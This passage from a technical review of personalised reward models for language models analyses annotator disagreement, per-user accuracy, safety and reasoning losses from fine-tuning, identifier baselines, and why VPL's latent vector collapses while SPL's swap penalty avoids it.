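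Disagreement among annotators doesn't guarantee a gain. On P-SOUPS, where a personalised model had the most to gain, the identifier model and GPO stayed at chance, while VPL gained 13 points and the user-embedding model gained 37.

For new users on PersonalLLM, GPO reached 83% with 30 labelled pairs from each user, against 74% for the single model. With 100 pairs it matched the 85% of individual models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gained at most one point.

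### Where the errors on TL;DR come from

On TL;DR, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match about 84% of an annotator's labels. The single reward model matched 64%. Of its 36 points of error, about 20 came from failing to predict the majority's choice and only 16 from annotators disagreeing with the majority. Some of those disagreements were surely careless labels, which no model could predict.

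Other single reward models fall short too, not just the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Dong's team used. Those trained on TL;DR by Bose's team, Lee's team and the researchers who collected the labels all scored between 60% and 66%, although they were tested on different sets of annotators. On this task, a developer can gain more by better predicting the preferences that annotators share than by modeling how individual annotators differ.

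### How an average hides a few large gains

Dong's team also reported accuracy for each of the eight PersonalLLM users. User 8's choices match the majority vote only 33% of the time.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 83% | 82% | 82% | 78% | 86% | 73% | 58% | 35% | 72% |
| Individual models | 87% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 89% | 89% | 73% | 71% | 81% |
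| User-embedding model | 90% | 83% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 95% | 88% | 57% | 84% |
| GPO | 83% | 46% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 84% | 49% | 81% | 72% |

The individual models gained about 9 points on average over the single model, but this average overstates the gain for most users. The first five users gained only 0.4 points on average, and two of them did worse than with the single model. Users 6, 7 and 8 gained 16, 15 and 36 points.

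GPO's average gain was about zero, but it raised User 8's accuracy by 46 points and lowered User 2's by 36. VPL is missing from the table because its eight scores were identical to the single model's, which would happen if its hidden vector had collapsed.

The single model's 35% accuracy for User 8 is below chance, as is the 42% that Chakraborty's team found for their smallest simulated minority. If such users made up 1% of the population, a 36-point gain for them would raise the population's average by 0.36 points.

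Models that predict each annotator's own labels have a related weakness. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models were less accurate for annotators who agreed less with others. It found no statistically significant positive association between accuracy and the number of labels an annotator had supplied. Annotators with unpopular opinions therefore tend to get the least accurate predictions, though they may still gain the most over a single model, as User 8 did.

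### The cost to safety and reasoning

Fine-tuning on personal preferences may make a reward model worse at judgments that don't depend on taste. Dong's team tested this with RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is better by general standards. They started from a reward model that already did well on it.

| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Existing reward model | 92% | 84% |
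| TL;DR | Single | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Individual | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Single | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Individual | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | Single | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 82% | 77% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" and put them at up to 20%, but the single model lost more than the individual models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, while the individual models lost 10 and 7. Fine-tuning on these labels therefore seems to cause the losses, and pooling contradictory labels makes them worse. A developer who trains an individual model on a user's preferences would still need to check it for such losses.

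### How often people repeat their own choices

The ceiling on real data depends heavily on $c$, and the best way to estimate $c$ is to ask people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

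The annotators preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

A repeat rate is lower than $c$, because a person can stray on either occasion. If the two judgements are independent, the repeat rate is

$$s=c^2+(1-c)^2$$

A repeat rate of 68% gives $c=0.8$, the value used in the 5.4-point example. Even a perfect model of these people's preferences would predict only 80% of their choices correctly.

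This estimate is rough. With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Changing from a slight preference to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, which lowered the rate. Any participants who remembered their first answers would have raised it. The TL;DR annotators were probably more consistent, since they matched the majority vote more than 80% of the time.

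Constructed users usually have $c=1$, which raises the ceiling. Users played by language models have other faults. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of 530 PRISM participants who returned for a second study. GPT-4o predicted their individual choices much less accurately than the participants' consistency would allow, and the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones.

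### Disagreement between people

Disagreement between two people mixes differences in taste with inconsistency. In the two-type model, the rate at which two randomly chosen annotators agree is

$$a=s-2dm(1-m)(2c-1)^2$$

If everyone had the same tastes, two people would agree exactly as often as one person agrees with themselves. The gap between $s$ and $a$ therefore measures taste, and rearranging gives the ceiling:

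$$d\cdot m\cdot(2c-1)=\frac{s-a}{2(1-m)(2c-1)}$$

In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, annotators agreed on 78.1% of preference judgements. The largest gain this allows depends partly on how consistent each annotator is. Suppose that annotators chose opposite responses whenever they disagreed. If they were perfectly consistent, the largest gain would be between 11 and 22 points, depending on the size of the minority. If each followed their own preference 90% of the time, they would repeat only 82% of their choices when asked again, and the largest gain would be between 2 and 5 points.

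Several other datasets with more than one annotator per pair show substantial disagreement:

- In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed half the time, counting a tie against a win as disagreement.
- In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators favoured different responses on 24% of pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.
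- In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social intelligence, three annotators chose from four possible labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, and all three differed on 8%.

If a third of the annotators were in the minority on HelpSteer2's contested pairs, the largest possible gain would be 8 points with perfect consistency and under 5 with $c=0.8$.

MultiPref can also be used to compare experts with crowdworkers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. With equal numbers of experts and crowdworkers, knowing which group an annotator belonged to would add at most 4.6 points on these pairs. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. Other differences between annotators, such as a taste for short answers, could add to the gain.

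### The responses people choose between

The contested share $d$ also depends on which responses people see. Two people with very different values will agree on a pair if neither response reflects those values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For each prompt, participants chose between responses that the researchers selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People within each country differed widely in their choices. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all the English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. Asking in a single prompt for four responses with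 diverse values raised this to 60%.

The lack of variety also affected training. The researchers had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's pairs according to one value at a time, then fine-tuned models on those labels. With PRISM's original responses, fine-tuning made the models express the chosen value only a little more often. With the more varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o supplied the labels, the users were constructed rather than real, but the result supports the complaint of Poddar's and Chen's teams that existing data understate how much people differ.

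The same researchers released Community Alignment, a dataset that uses the more varied responses. It includes 2,582 prompts labelled by at least ten people each, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Its ceiling may well be higher than PRISM's, but a higher ceiling wouldn't necessarily apply to an assistant whose candidate responses are all alike, because a reward model can only choose among the responses it is given.

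### What Chatbot Arena and PRISM can show

Neither Chatbot Arena nor PRISM allows a direct estimate of $d$, because only one person judges each conversation. Researchers have instead looked for differences in people's overall patterns of choice.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, studied the 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 language models from each user's votes, using both Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, and the Bradley-Terry method, which fits all of a user's votes at once. They then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the ranking from all users. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched, and 0 that they were unrelated.

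The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that overall rankings do not reflect most users' preferences.

Much of this divergence could be noise. The average user made about 59 comparisons, so each of the 20 models appeared in about six. A win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 points, which is enough to reorder the models even if all users had the same tastes. Both 0.43 and 0.04 were computed from the same votes, so the gap between them reflects the ranking method rather than the users. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may instead be more sensitive to chance when votes are few. Users also asked about different topics, and a model that is better at code will rank higher for a programmer even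 if everyone agrees on what good code is.

The study doesn't report a simple check, which is to split each user's votes in half and see how well the two rankings agree. It reports that a user's topics and writing style helped predict their model ratings, with an error 35% lower than a simple average for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. But the test had only 18 users, and the team had used the same 18 to choose the design of the prediction models.

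PRISM provides better evidence that lasting differences exist. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed how 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses. They measured twelve features of each response, such as length and formatting, and estimated how much each feature affected each person's ratings. People differed in stable ways, especially over length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation.

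Accounting for these differences hardly improved predictions of held-out choices. The most useful personal information added 0.13 points of accuracy, while a stronger model of the pooled ratings added 1.11. PRISM's participants do have different tastes, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could detect only differences that show up in their features, so a model that reads the full text might find more.

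## What annotator identifiers contribute on their own

A latent-variable model may beat a single reward model because its data identify which labels came from the same person, information the single model lacks, or because its encoder turns that information into a hidden vector describing the person, or both. A much simpler model given the same information might gain just as much.

A third model can separate the two effects. It uses annotator identifiers but has no latent structure. Writing $A$ for pairwise accuracy,

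$$A_{\text{latent}}-A_{\text{single}}=\big(A_{\text{identifier}}-A_{\text{single}}\big)+\big(A_{\text{latent}}-A_{\text{identifier}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the value of knowing who gave each label, and the second is the value of the latent structure. A study that compares only the latent-variable model with the single model measures their sum.

### A ladder of baselines

Several models could fill the middle position. The table lists them between the single model and the latent-variable model.

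| Model | What it learns about each annotator | Can it rank a pair differently for different people? | What it does for a new annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Nothing | No | Uses the same reward as for everyone |
| Scale and offset | Two numbers that adjust the single model's scores | No, if the scale is positive | Fits the two numbers to a few ratings |
| Identifier in the prompt | Whatever the shared network associates with the identifier | Yes | Has nothing to go on |
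| User embedding | A list of numbers, learned in training | Yes | Uses a generic embedding |
| One model per annotator | A whole reward model | Yes | Needs a new model |
| Latent-variable model | A hidden vector, computed from context labels | Yes | Computes a vector from a few labels |

Accuracy doesn't necessarily rise from one row to the next. For example, a separate model for each annotator is very flexible but can't learn from other annotators' labels. The fairest estimate of what identifiers contribute therefore comes from the best of the four middle models, tuned as carefully as the latent-variable model.

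### Why scale and offset can't improve accuracy

People use rating scales differently. One person gives most responses 80 out of 100, and another rarely goes above 60. A simple correction adjusts the single model's reward for annotator $a$ to $\alpha_a r(x,y)+\beta_a$. The gap between two responses then becomes

$$\big(\alpha_a r(x,y_1)+\beta_a\big)-\big(\alpha_a r(x,y_2)+\beta_a\big)=\alpha_a\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

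The offset $\beta_a$ cancels in the reward gap between two responses. If the scale $\alpha_a$ is positive, the gap keeps its sign, so the same response ranks higher and pairwise accuracy doesn't change. The scale can still improve calibration by changing the predicted probability. For a reward gap of one, a scale of two raises the probability from 73% to 88%, and a scale of one half lowers it to 62%.

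*PEBS* applies this correction to 1,394 PRISM participants. It predicts the score each person gave a response, from 0 to 100, by fitting a straight line to the single model's rewards. A line fitted to one person's few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each person's offset towards the population average:

$$\hat\beta_a^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_a\hat\beta_a+(1-\omega_a)\beta_{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_a=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_a}$$

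Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of people's true offsets, and $V_a$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. With the paper's figures for PRISM, the weight on a person's own estimate is about 0.51 after five ratings and 0.81 after 20. The method shrinks the scales in the same way.

| Correction to the single model's scores | Typical error (points out of 100) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.5 | – |
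| A separate line for each person, no shrinkage | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Shrunken offsets only | 23.6 | 7.5% |
| Shrunken offsets and scales (PEBS) | 23.3 | 8.6% |

Pairwise accuracy was 68.3% with or without the correction, which algebraically cannot change it. Moving to a larger base model raised accuracy by about three points.

Most of the reduction in error comes from the offsets, which capture how generously each person rates. This part of the reduction remained when the reward scores were shuffled so that they carried no information about the responses. The reduction in error fell from 8.6% to 5.9% when the test ratings came from a conversation not used for fitting.

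The correction lowered the average Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Any improvement must come from the scales, because the offsets cancel within each pair. The paper instead attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets.

People whose tastes are broadly the reverse of the majority's seem to be very rare in PRISM. A negative fitted scale would mean that a person tends to prefer what the single model ranks lower. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative scale after shrinkage, although shrinkage hides some weak cases.

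Demographic information is a poor substitute for annotator identifiers. Of six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation, only gender had a statistically significant link to people's offsets or scales, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that models predicting how individuals label subjective texts worked best with an identifier for each annotator, and that adding demographic attributes to the identifier did not help.

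### A learned embedding for each user

A model has to change the ranking of some pairs to gain accuracy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, gave each annotator $a$ a learned embedding made of a shared part and a personal part, $e_a=e_0+o_a$. The language model reads the embedding as if it were extra words at the start of the prompt. For a reward model, the training loss is the average of

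$$-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,e_a)-r(x,y^-,e_a)\big)-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,e_0)-r(x,y^-,e_0)\big)$$

The second term trains the shared part on its own, so that it can serve new users.

The team's experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response, and the accuracies below are based on that reward. The data were Reddit TL;DR summaries with labels rewritten to create artificial users. Among the ten busiest workers, seven were relabeled to always prefer the longer summary and three to always prefer the shorter one.

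| Model | Seen workers, all | Majority | Minority | Unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| One embedding per worker | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Embeddings blended from five shared vectors | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Embeddings blended from two shared vectors | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

Identifiers alone raised accuracy for seen workers by 32 points. Building the embeddings from five shared vectors, much like PAL's prototypes, added another 0.1 points. With only two shared vectors, accuracy fell by 18 points, even though there were exactly two types of worker. Results varied widely among the three minority workers, so training may have produced a good blend of the vectors for only some of them. A latent structure that matches how the data were generated can still be harder to train than a separate embedding for each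 worker.

The identifiers added nothing for unseen workers, because the model has only the shared embedding for them and so behaves like a single reward model. The plain embedding also learned from about 2,300 comparisons per worker, far more than most people in PRISM or Chatbot Arena provide.

### Embeddings and inferred vectors on the same data

Dong and colleagues later trained a user-embedding model and VPL on the same three datasets, so we can use the two models' accuracies to split VPL's gain into its two parts.

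| Dataset | Value of identifiers (user embedding minus single model) | Value of latent structure (VPL minus user embedding) | VPL's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | +37 points | −24 points | +13 points |
| PersonalLLM | +14 points | −14 points | 0 points |
| TL;DR | +4 points | −4 points | 0 points |

On every dataset, knowing who gave each label improved results for seen users more than VPL did. VPL achieved about a third of that gain on P-SOUPS and none of it on the other two datasets. Putting the identifier in the prompt, however, helped very little, so testing only that baseline would have made identifiers look useless.

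Part of the difference between the user-embedding model and VPL comes from how much information each one uses. The user-embedding model learns from all of a person's training labels, which number in the thousands on P-SOUPS, while VPL has to infer the person again from a set of context labels. The negative numbers therefore don't prove that latent structure is harmful. Only the TL;DR row comes from real annotators.

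### Reward features

A fairer comparison would give both models the same few labels from each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) came close to making this comparison on the four types of UltraFeedback user that Poddar and colleagues constructed. Its reward-feature model is a form of reward factorization, developed at about the same time as LoRe and Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF. Like PReF, it fits a new person's weights by logistic regression.

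Given two to eight labels from each user, the reward-feature model scored 61.6%, compared with the 61.5% that Poddar's team reported for VPL. VPL's trained encoder thus had no measurable advantage over logistic regression on good features. The comparison may favour reward features, though, because Barreto's team used a 2-billion-parameter language model and VPL's figure comes from the much smaller GPT-2.

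Another experiment shows that identifiers also matter while the features are being learned. It used constructed users who each like or dislike 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Each user picks the response with the higher total score, where liked properties add to the score and disliked ones subtract from it. Sixty users supplied the training labels, and the test used 500 new users with ten labels each.

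| Model | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 62.6% |
| Single model with its last layer refitted for each user | 62.9% |
| Reward features learned with identifiers | 70.5% |

The refitted model and the reward-feature model had the same ten labels from each new user, and both predict with a weighted sum of features. But the refitted model's features came from training on pooled labels. If some people like adverbs and others dislike them, much of the effect cancels in the pooled data, so training does little to make the network represent adverbs, and refitting the last layer can't add a feature the network hasn't learned.

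The refitted model is a poor measure of how much identifiers help because it uses them too late. It also had to estimate 1,024 weights per user from ten labels, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model, and its learning rate was so low that its weights may barely have changed.

### How many labels identify a type

An identifier is useful only if it links enough labels to reveal something about the person. In the earlier example, two types of annotator disagree on 30% of pairs, and each annotator follows their own type's preference 80% of the time. Suppose a model already knows what each type prefers.

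A label on a contested pair is four times as likely from one type as from the other. It therefore shifts the log odds by $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, a unit of evidence in which one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The shift is towards the right type 80% of the time and towards the wrong one 20% of the time. Labels on the other 70% of pairs carry no evidence. The average evidence per random label is

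$$0.3\times(0.8-0.2)\times\ln 4\approx 0.25\text{ nats}$$

Seven labels supply about 1.75 nats of evidence on average, which turns even odds into odds of nearly 6 to 1. After seven random labels, the evidence favours the right type for 71% of annotators and the wrong type for 9%. For the other 20% it favours neither, usually because they labelled no contested pairs or because two of their labels cancelled out.

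When the smaller type made up 30% of annotators, the largest possible gain was 5.4 points. A model that has to infer an annotator's type would gain about 2.2 points with five random labels, 2.7 with seven and 4.5 with 20. A typical Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark from Ryan and colleagues has about five context labels, which would yield less than half the possible gain even with a perfect model of both types. Collecting labels only on contested pairs would help greatly, since two such labels provide nearly as much evidence as seven random ones.

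More types require more labels. The 13 likes and dislikes in the experiment by Barreto and colleagues produce 8,192 types, and a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so singling out one type takes at least 13 labels. A model can make useful predictions before that, but not from very few labels:

| Labels from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
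| Accuracy of the reward-feature model | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

With five labels or fewer, the reward-feature model scored below the single model's 62.6%. Shrinking the weights towards those of a typical user might have avoided this loss, but shrinkage also needs good estimates. With about three ratings per person, *PEBS* had larger errors than one line for everybody, and its errors were smaller only from five ratings.

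Collecting more labels per person means recruiting fewer people for the same budget. Barreto's team prove a bound on the difference between a fixed model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. The bound depends on

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid a)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid a]\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one label and $n$ is the number of labels per annotator. Extra labels from the same people shrink only the first term, the variation within each person. Reducing the effect of the second, the variation between people, takes more people. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest with one label per annotator. An identifier attached to only one label links it to nothing, however, so a dataset collected that way would suit a single model and be useless for learning how people differ.

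### Shuffling the identifiers

Even a comparison with a user-embedding model can't fully show whether a gain comes from capturing individual preferences, because a personalised model usually has extra parameters and a different training procedure, either of which could raise accuracy. Researchers can check by shuffling the identifiers in the training data and retraining the model. Each identifier keeps the same number of labels, but they now come from a random mix of people. Any remaining lead over the single model must come from the architecture or the training. This control could show, for example, whether the half-point gain of Cai and colleagues' method on PRISM comes from personal weights or from better shared reward functions.

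A version that takes less compute keeps the trained model unchanged and gives it another person's identifier or context labels at test time. It's also easy to repeat. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommender systems, averaged results over five random reassignments of users' weights. Using 20 reassignments instead changed the measured gap by at most 0.11 points.

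But swapping annotators at test time can exaggerate the gain from personalization. In the two-type example, a model that always knew the annotator's type would lose 7.6 points if it used a random other annotator's type, more than the 5.4 points it gains over a single model. Zhang and colleagues' test of P-GenRM with only similar users' histories has the same problem.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured related problems in a model that assigns news articles to categories. A user's own history added 2.3 points over a model trained without any history. Removing the history only at test time made the gain look like 4.8 points, because the model had learned to rely on it. Swapping histories also changes their topics, and the category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's. The same could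 happen with PRISM, where people write their own prompts, so a reward model should be tested with labels from someone who asks about similar things.

Among studies of reward models, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) comes closest to this control. It scores each person's held-out pairs with a reward fitted to that person, one fitted to a random other person and one fitted to everybody. The paper defines the gain from personalization as how much better the person's own reward performs than the other person's, which can exaggerate the gain in the same way. Comparing the person's own reward with the one fitted to everybody better measures the gain over a single model. No study appears to have retrained a mixture or latent-variable reward model on shuffled identifiers.

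## Tuning budgets, collapsed latent variables and repeat runs

A new model can also beat the single reward model because its designers tuned it more carefully. They may search through many settings for their own method but run the baselines with settings that someone else chose for other data. The difference then reflects both personalisation and tuning. One way to separate the two is to rerun an older method on new language models and see whether its gain holds. Kim and Kim did this for VPL, although they were also proposing a competitor, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL).

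### VPL on newer language models

Kim and Kim used two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the constructed users that Poddar and colleagues introduced with VPL. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds.

| Language model | Users | Single reward model | Distributional model | VPL | SPL | Gain of SPL over single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Pets | 57.5% | 62.0% | 99.7% | 100% | 42.5 points |
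| 3B | UltraFeedback, two types | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 1.0 point |
| 3B | UltraFeedback, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 4.5 points |
| 8B | Pets | 60.7% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 100% | 39.3 points |
| 8B | UltraFeedback, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 1.1 points |
| 8B | UltraFeedback, four types | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 4.8 points |

On both UltraFeedback datasets, VPL scored within 0.3 points of the single reward model. In the original study, VPL had gained 25 to 29 points with two types of user and 8 points with four. SPL recovered part of the gain with four types and very little with two.

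### Why the original gain disappeared

The two studies use the same names for their datasets, but their set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Poddar and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-2, Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Data per user type | About 4,000 pairs with two types, 7,500 with four | 30,839 samples with two types or four |
| Pairs on which two types agree | Removed | Apparently kept |
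| Context labels per user | 8 with two types, 2 to 8 with four | Up to 8 |
| Questions the context labels come from | 100 (GPT-2) or 16 (Llama 2) | 16 |
| Weight on the KL penalty | 0 | $3\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Single reward model, two types | 47% to 50% | 62% to 63% |

The last row gives the best clue to which pairs Kim and Kim tested on. A single model can't beat 50% when two types of user disagree on every test pair. For it to reach 62.6%, the types must agree on at least a quarter of the pairs, even if it gets all of those right. Kim and Kim must therefore have tested on many pairs that Poddar's team had filtered out.

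The dataset sizes support the same conclusion. Kim and Kim's four-type dataset is exactly twice as large as their two-type dataset, which suggests that they built both from the same pairs. A filter that keeps only the pairs on which the chosen types disagree would probably not leave equal numbers per type, and the original filter did not.

Kim and Kim don't report how many of their pairs are contested, so SPL's 1.1-point gain is hard to judge. With two equally common types, knowing each user's type could add at most about three points if the types disagree on one pair in sixteen, or 25 points if they disagree on half the pairs. SPL's gain would be about a third of the possible improvement in the first case and less than a twentieth in the second.

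Keeping the agreed pairs also makes it harder to infer a user's type. In the original two-type data, every context label came from a contested pair, so a single answer was enough to identify the type. In the rerun, both types may give the same answer to some or most of the 16 questions.

The language model may have contributed too. On Pets, VPL scored 99.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model but only 75.3% with the larger one. Still, VPL can work with a large language model, as it did with Llama 2 7B in the original study.

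The KL penalty also differed. Poddar and colleagues list a weight of zero for UltraFeedback, which switches off the penalty that pulls each user's latent vector towards a standard normal distribution. Kim and Kim tried three weights but not zero, so they did not rerun the exact configuration behind the original result. Running VPL on Kim and Kim's data with a weight of zero would show how much the penalty matters.

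### How the hidden vector collapses

Kim and Kim attribute VPL's failure to posterior collapse, a problem that researchers already knew from variational autoencoders, the generative models on which VPL is based. Collapse reinforces itself:

1. At the start of training, the encoder hasn't yet learned to summarise a user's context labels, so the hidden vector $z$ is close to noise.
2. The reward network also receives the full prompt and response. It can lower its loss by learning what most users like, without using $z$.
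3. As the reward depends less on $z$, changes to the encoder have less effect on the loss, and the encoder gets little signal about how to improve.
4. The KL penalty keeps acting on the encoder, and now almost nothing opposes it.
5. The encoder ends up producing nearly the same distribution for everyone. A sample of $z$ is then noise, and the reward network does best by disregarding it.

For a vector with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in each dimension $j$, the penalty is

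$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big)$$

The KL term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, whoever the user is. In Kim and Kim's VPL runs, the means and variances carried some signal at first but soon drifted to these values. Kim and Kim also replaced the encoder's $z$ with random noise. This hardly changed the predicted probabilities under VPL, whereas under SPL the encoder's $z$ kept an advantage over noise throughout training.

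The percentage of active units shows how far the hidden vector has collapsed. A dimension of the vector is active if the variance of its mean across users in the test data is above a threshold, here 0.005. If 0% of the 1,024 dimensions are active, the encoder gives every user practically the same means, while at 90%, about 920 dimensions respond to the context labels.

With four types of user, VPL had no active units at any of the three KL weights, with either language model. With two types, the result depended on the weight:

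| KL weight | VPL active units, 3B | VPL accuracy, 3B | VPL active units, 8B | VPL accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0% | 62.0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 88% | 62.4% | 91% | 62.7% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 14% | 62.3% | 91% | 62.5% |
| Single reward model | – | 62.3% | – | 62.6% |

Preventing collapse did not help here. With the larger language model, VPL's accuracy was almost the same with no active units as with 91% active. An active unit responds to something in the context labels, but that may be the topic of the questions or the style of the responses rather than the user's values. When Kim and Kim tested four types with only two to four context labels per user, about 31% of VPL's units were active, but it scored no better than the single model. Researchers who report active units therefore also need to report whether $z$ improves predictions.

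Collapse at the smallest KL weight is odd, because a weaker penalty should make it less likely. The penalty was also tiny. If all 1,024 means were 1 or −1 and all standard deviations were 1, the KL term would be 512, which at a weight of $3\times10^{-6}$ would add only 0.0015 to a loss of about 0.65. A hidden vector with even slight predictive value could lower the loss by more than that. The main problem was therefore probably that the encoder never learned anything useful, as in the first three steps above, rather than that the penalty erased what it had learned.

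Collapse doesn't explain every poor result for VPL. Lee and colleagues found that VPL did much worse than the single reward model on PersonalLLM, but a fully collapsed model should do about as well as the single reward model.

### The swapped annotator

For SPL's remedy, Kim and Kim first create an imaginary opposite of each user by reversing every context label, so that the chosen response becomes the rejected one. An encoder that uses the labels should give this swapped annotator a very different vector. In a VPL run on Pets that had not collapsed, the swapped annotator's means ended up close to the negatives of the original user's, while the variances stayed the same. In a collapsed run, swapping the labels changed neither the means nor the variances.

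SPL turns this pattern into a training signal. It adds a small multiple of

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

to the loss, where $\ell$ lists the logarithms of the variances and $\eta$ is 0.1. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the encoder disregards the labels, $\mu$ equals $\mu_{\text{swap}}$ and the first term is at its maximum of 1. If the means are exact opposites, it is zero.

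SPL makes two further changes. First, it applies a series of transformations that turn the encoder's Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, using one input that reverses when the labels are swapped and another that stays the same. Second, the reward network uses the resulting vector $z$ to rescale and shift its representation of each response, so $z$ affects the reward more directly.

The experiments on four types show what each part contributes with the 8-billion-parameter model:

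| Parts of SPL in use | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Swap penalty only | 57.2% | 0% |
| Direct use of $z$ only | 57.0% | 0% |
| Flexible shape only | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flexible shape and swap penalty | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flexible shape and direct use of $z$ | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

The versions with no active units score about the same as the single model, despite their extra components. This is evidence that SPL's gain comes from information about users rather than from a larger network. The swap penalty adds only 0.1 points once the other two parts are in place, although the flexible shape also uses swapped labels. The penalty matters more with the smaller language model, where removing it lowers accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

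SPL also needs enough context labels. With two to four instead of the usual eight, it beat the single model by 1.2 points (58.1% to 56.9%). A typical Chatbot Arena user supplies about five, and less consistently.

Kim and Kim tuned SPL more than the other methods. They varied the KL weight for both SPL and VPL, but for SPL they also tested four weights for the swap penalty, four values of $\eta$ and three depths for the series of transformations. They list training and evaluation samples but no separate validation set. The best score in the search for the penalty weight, 61.56%, is also SPL's main reported result for the smaller model. Choosing settings by their test scores inflates a result, though probably not by much here, since even the worst of the four penalty weights gave 59.7%, 2.7 points above the single model.

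*VISTA* (2026), a paper by other researchers, infers a person's values from a few survey answers. It describes posterior collapse as a known limitation of VPL and adds SPL's swap penalty to its own training. For each user, it also adjusts the mean of the encoder's output for 100 steps to fit that user's answers. VISTA predicts survey answers rather than choices between responses, so it doesn't retest SPL's gain. SPL has so far been tried mainly on constructed users.

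### What each side received

The table compares the effort that four studies put into their personalised models and into their single reward models. The second column includes only the searches that the papers describe.

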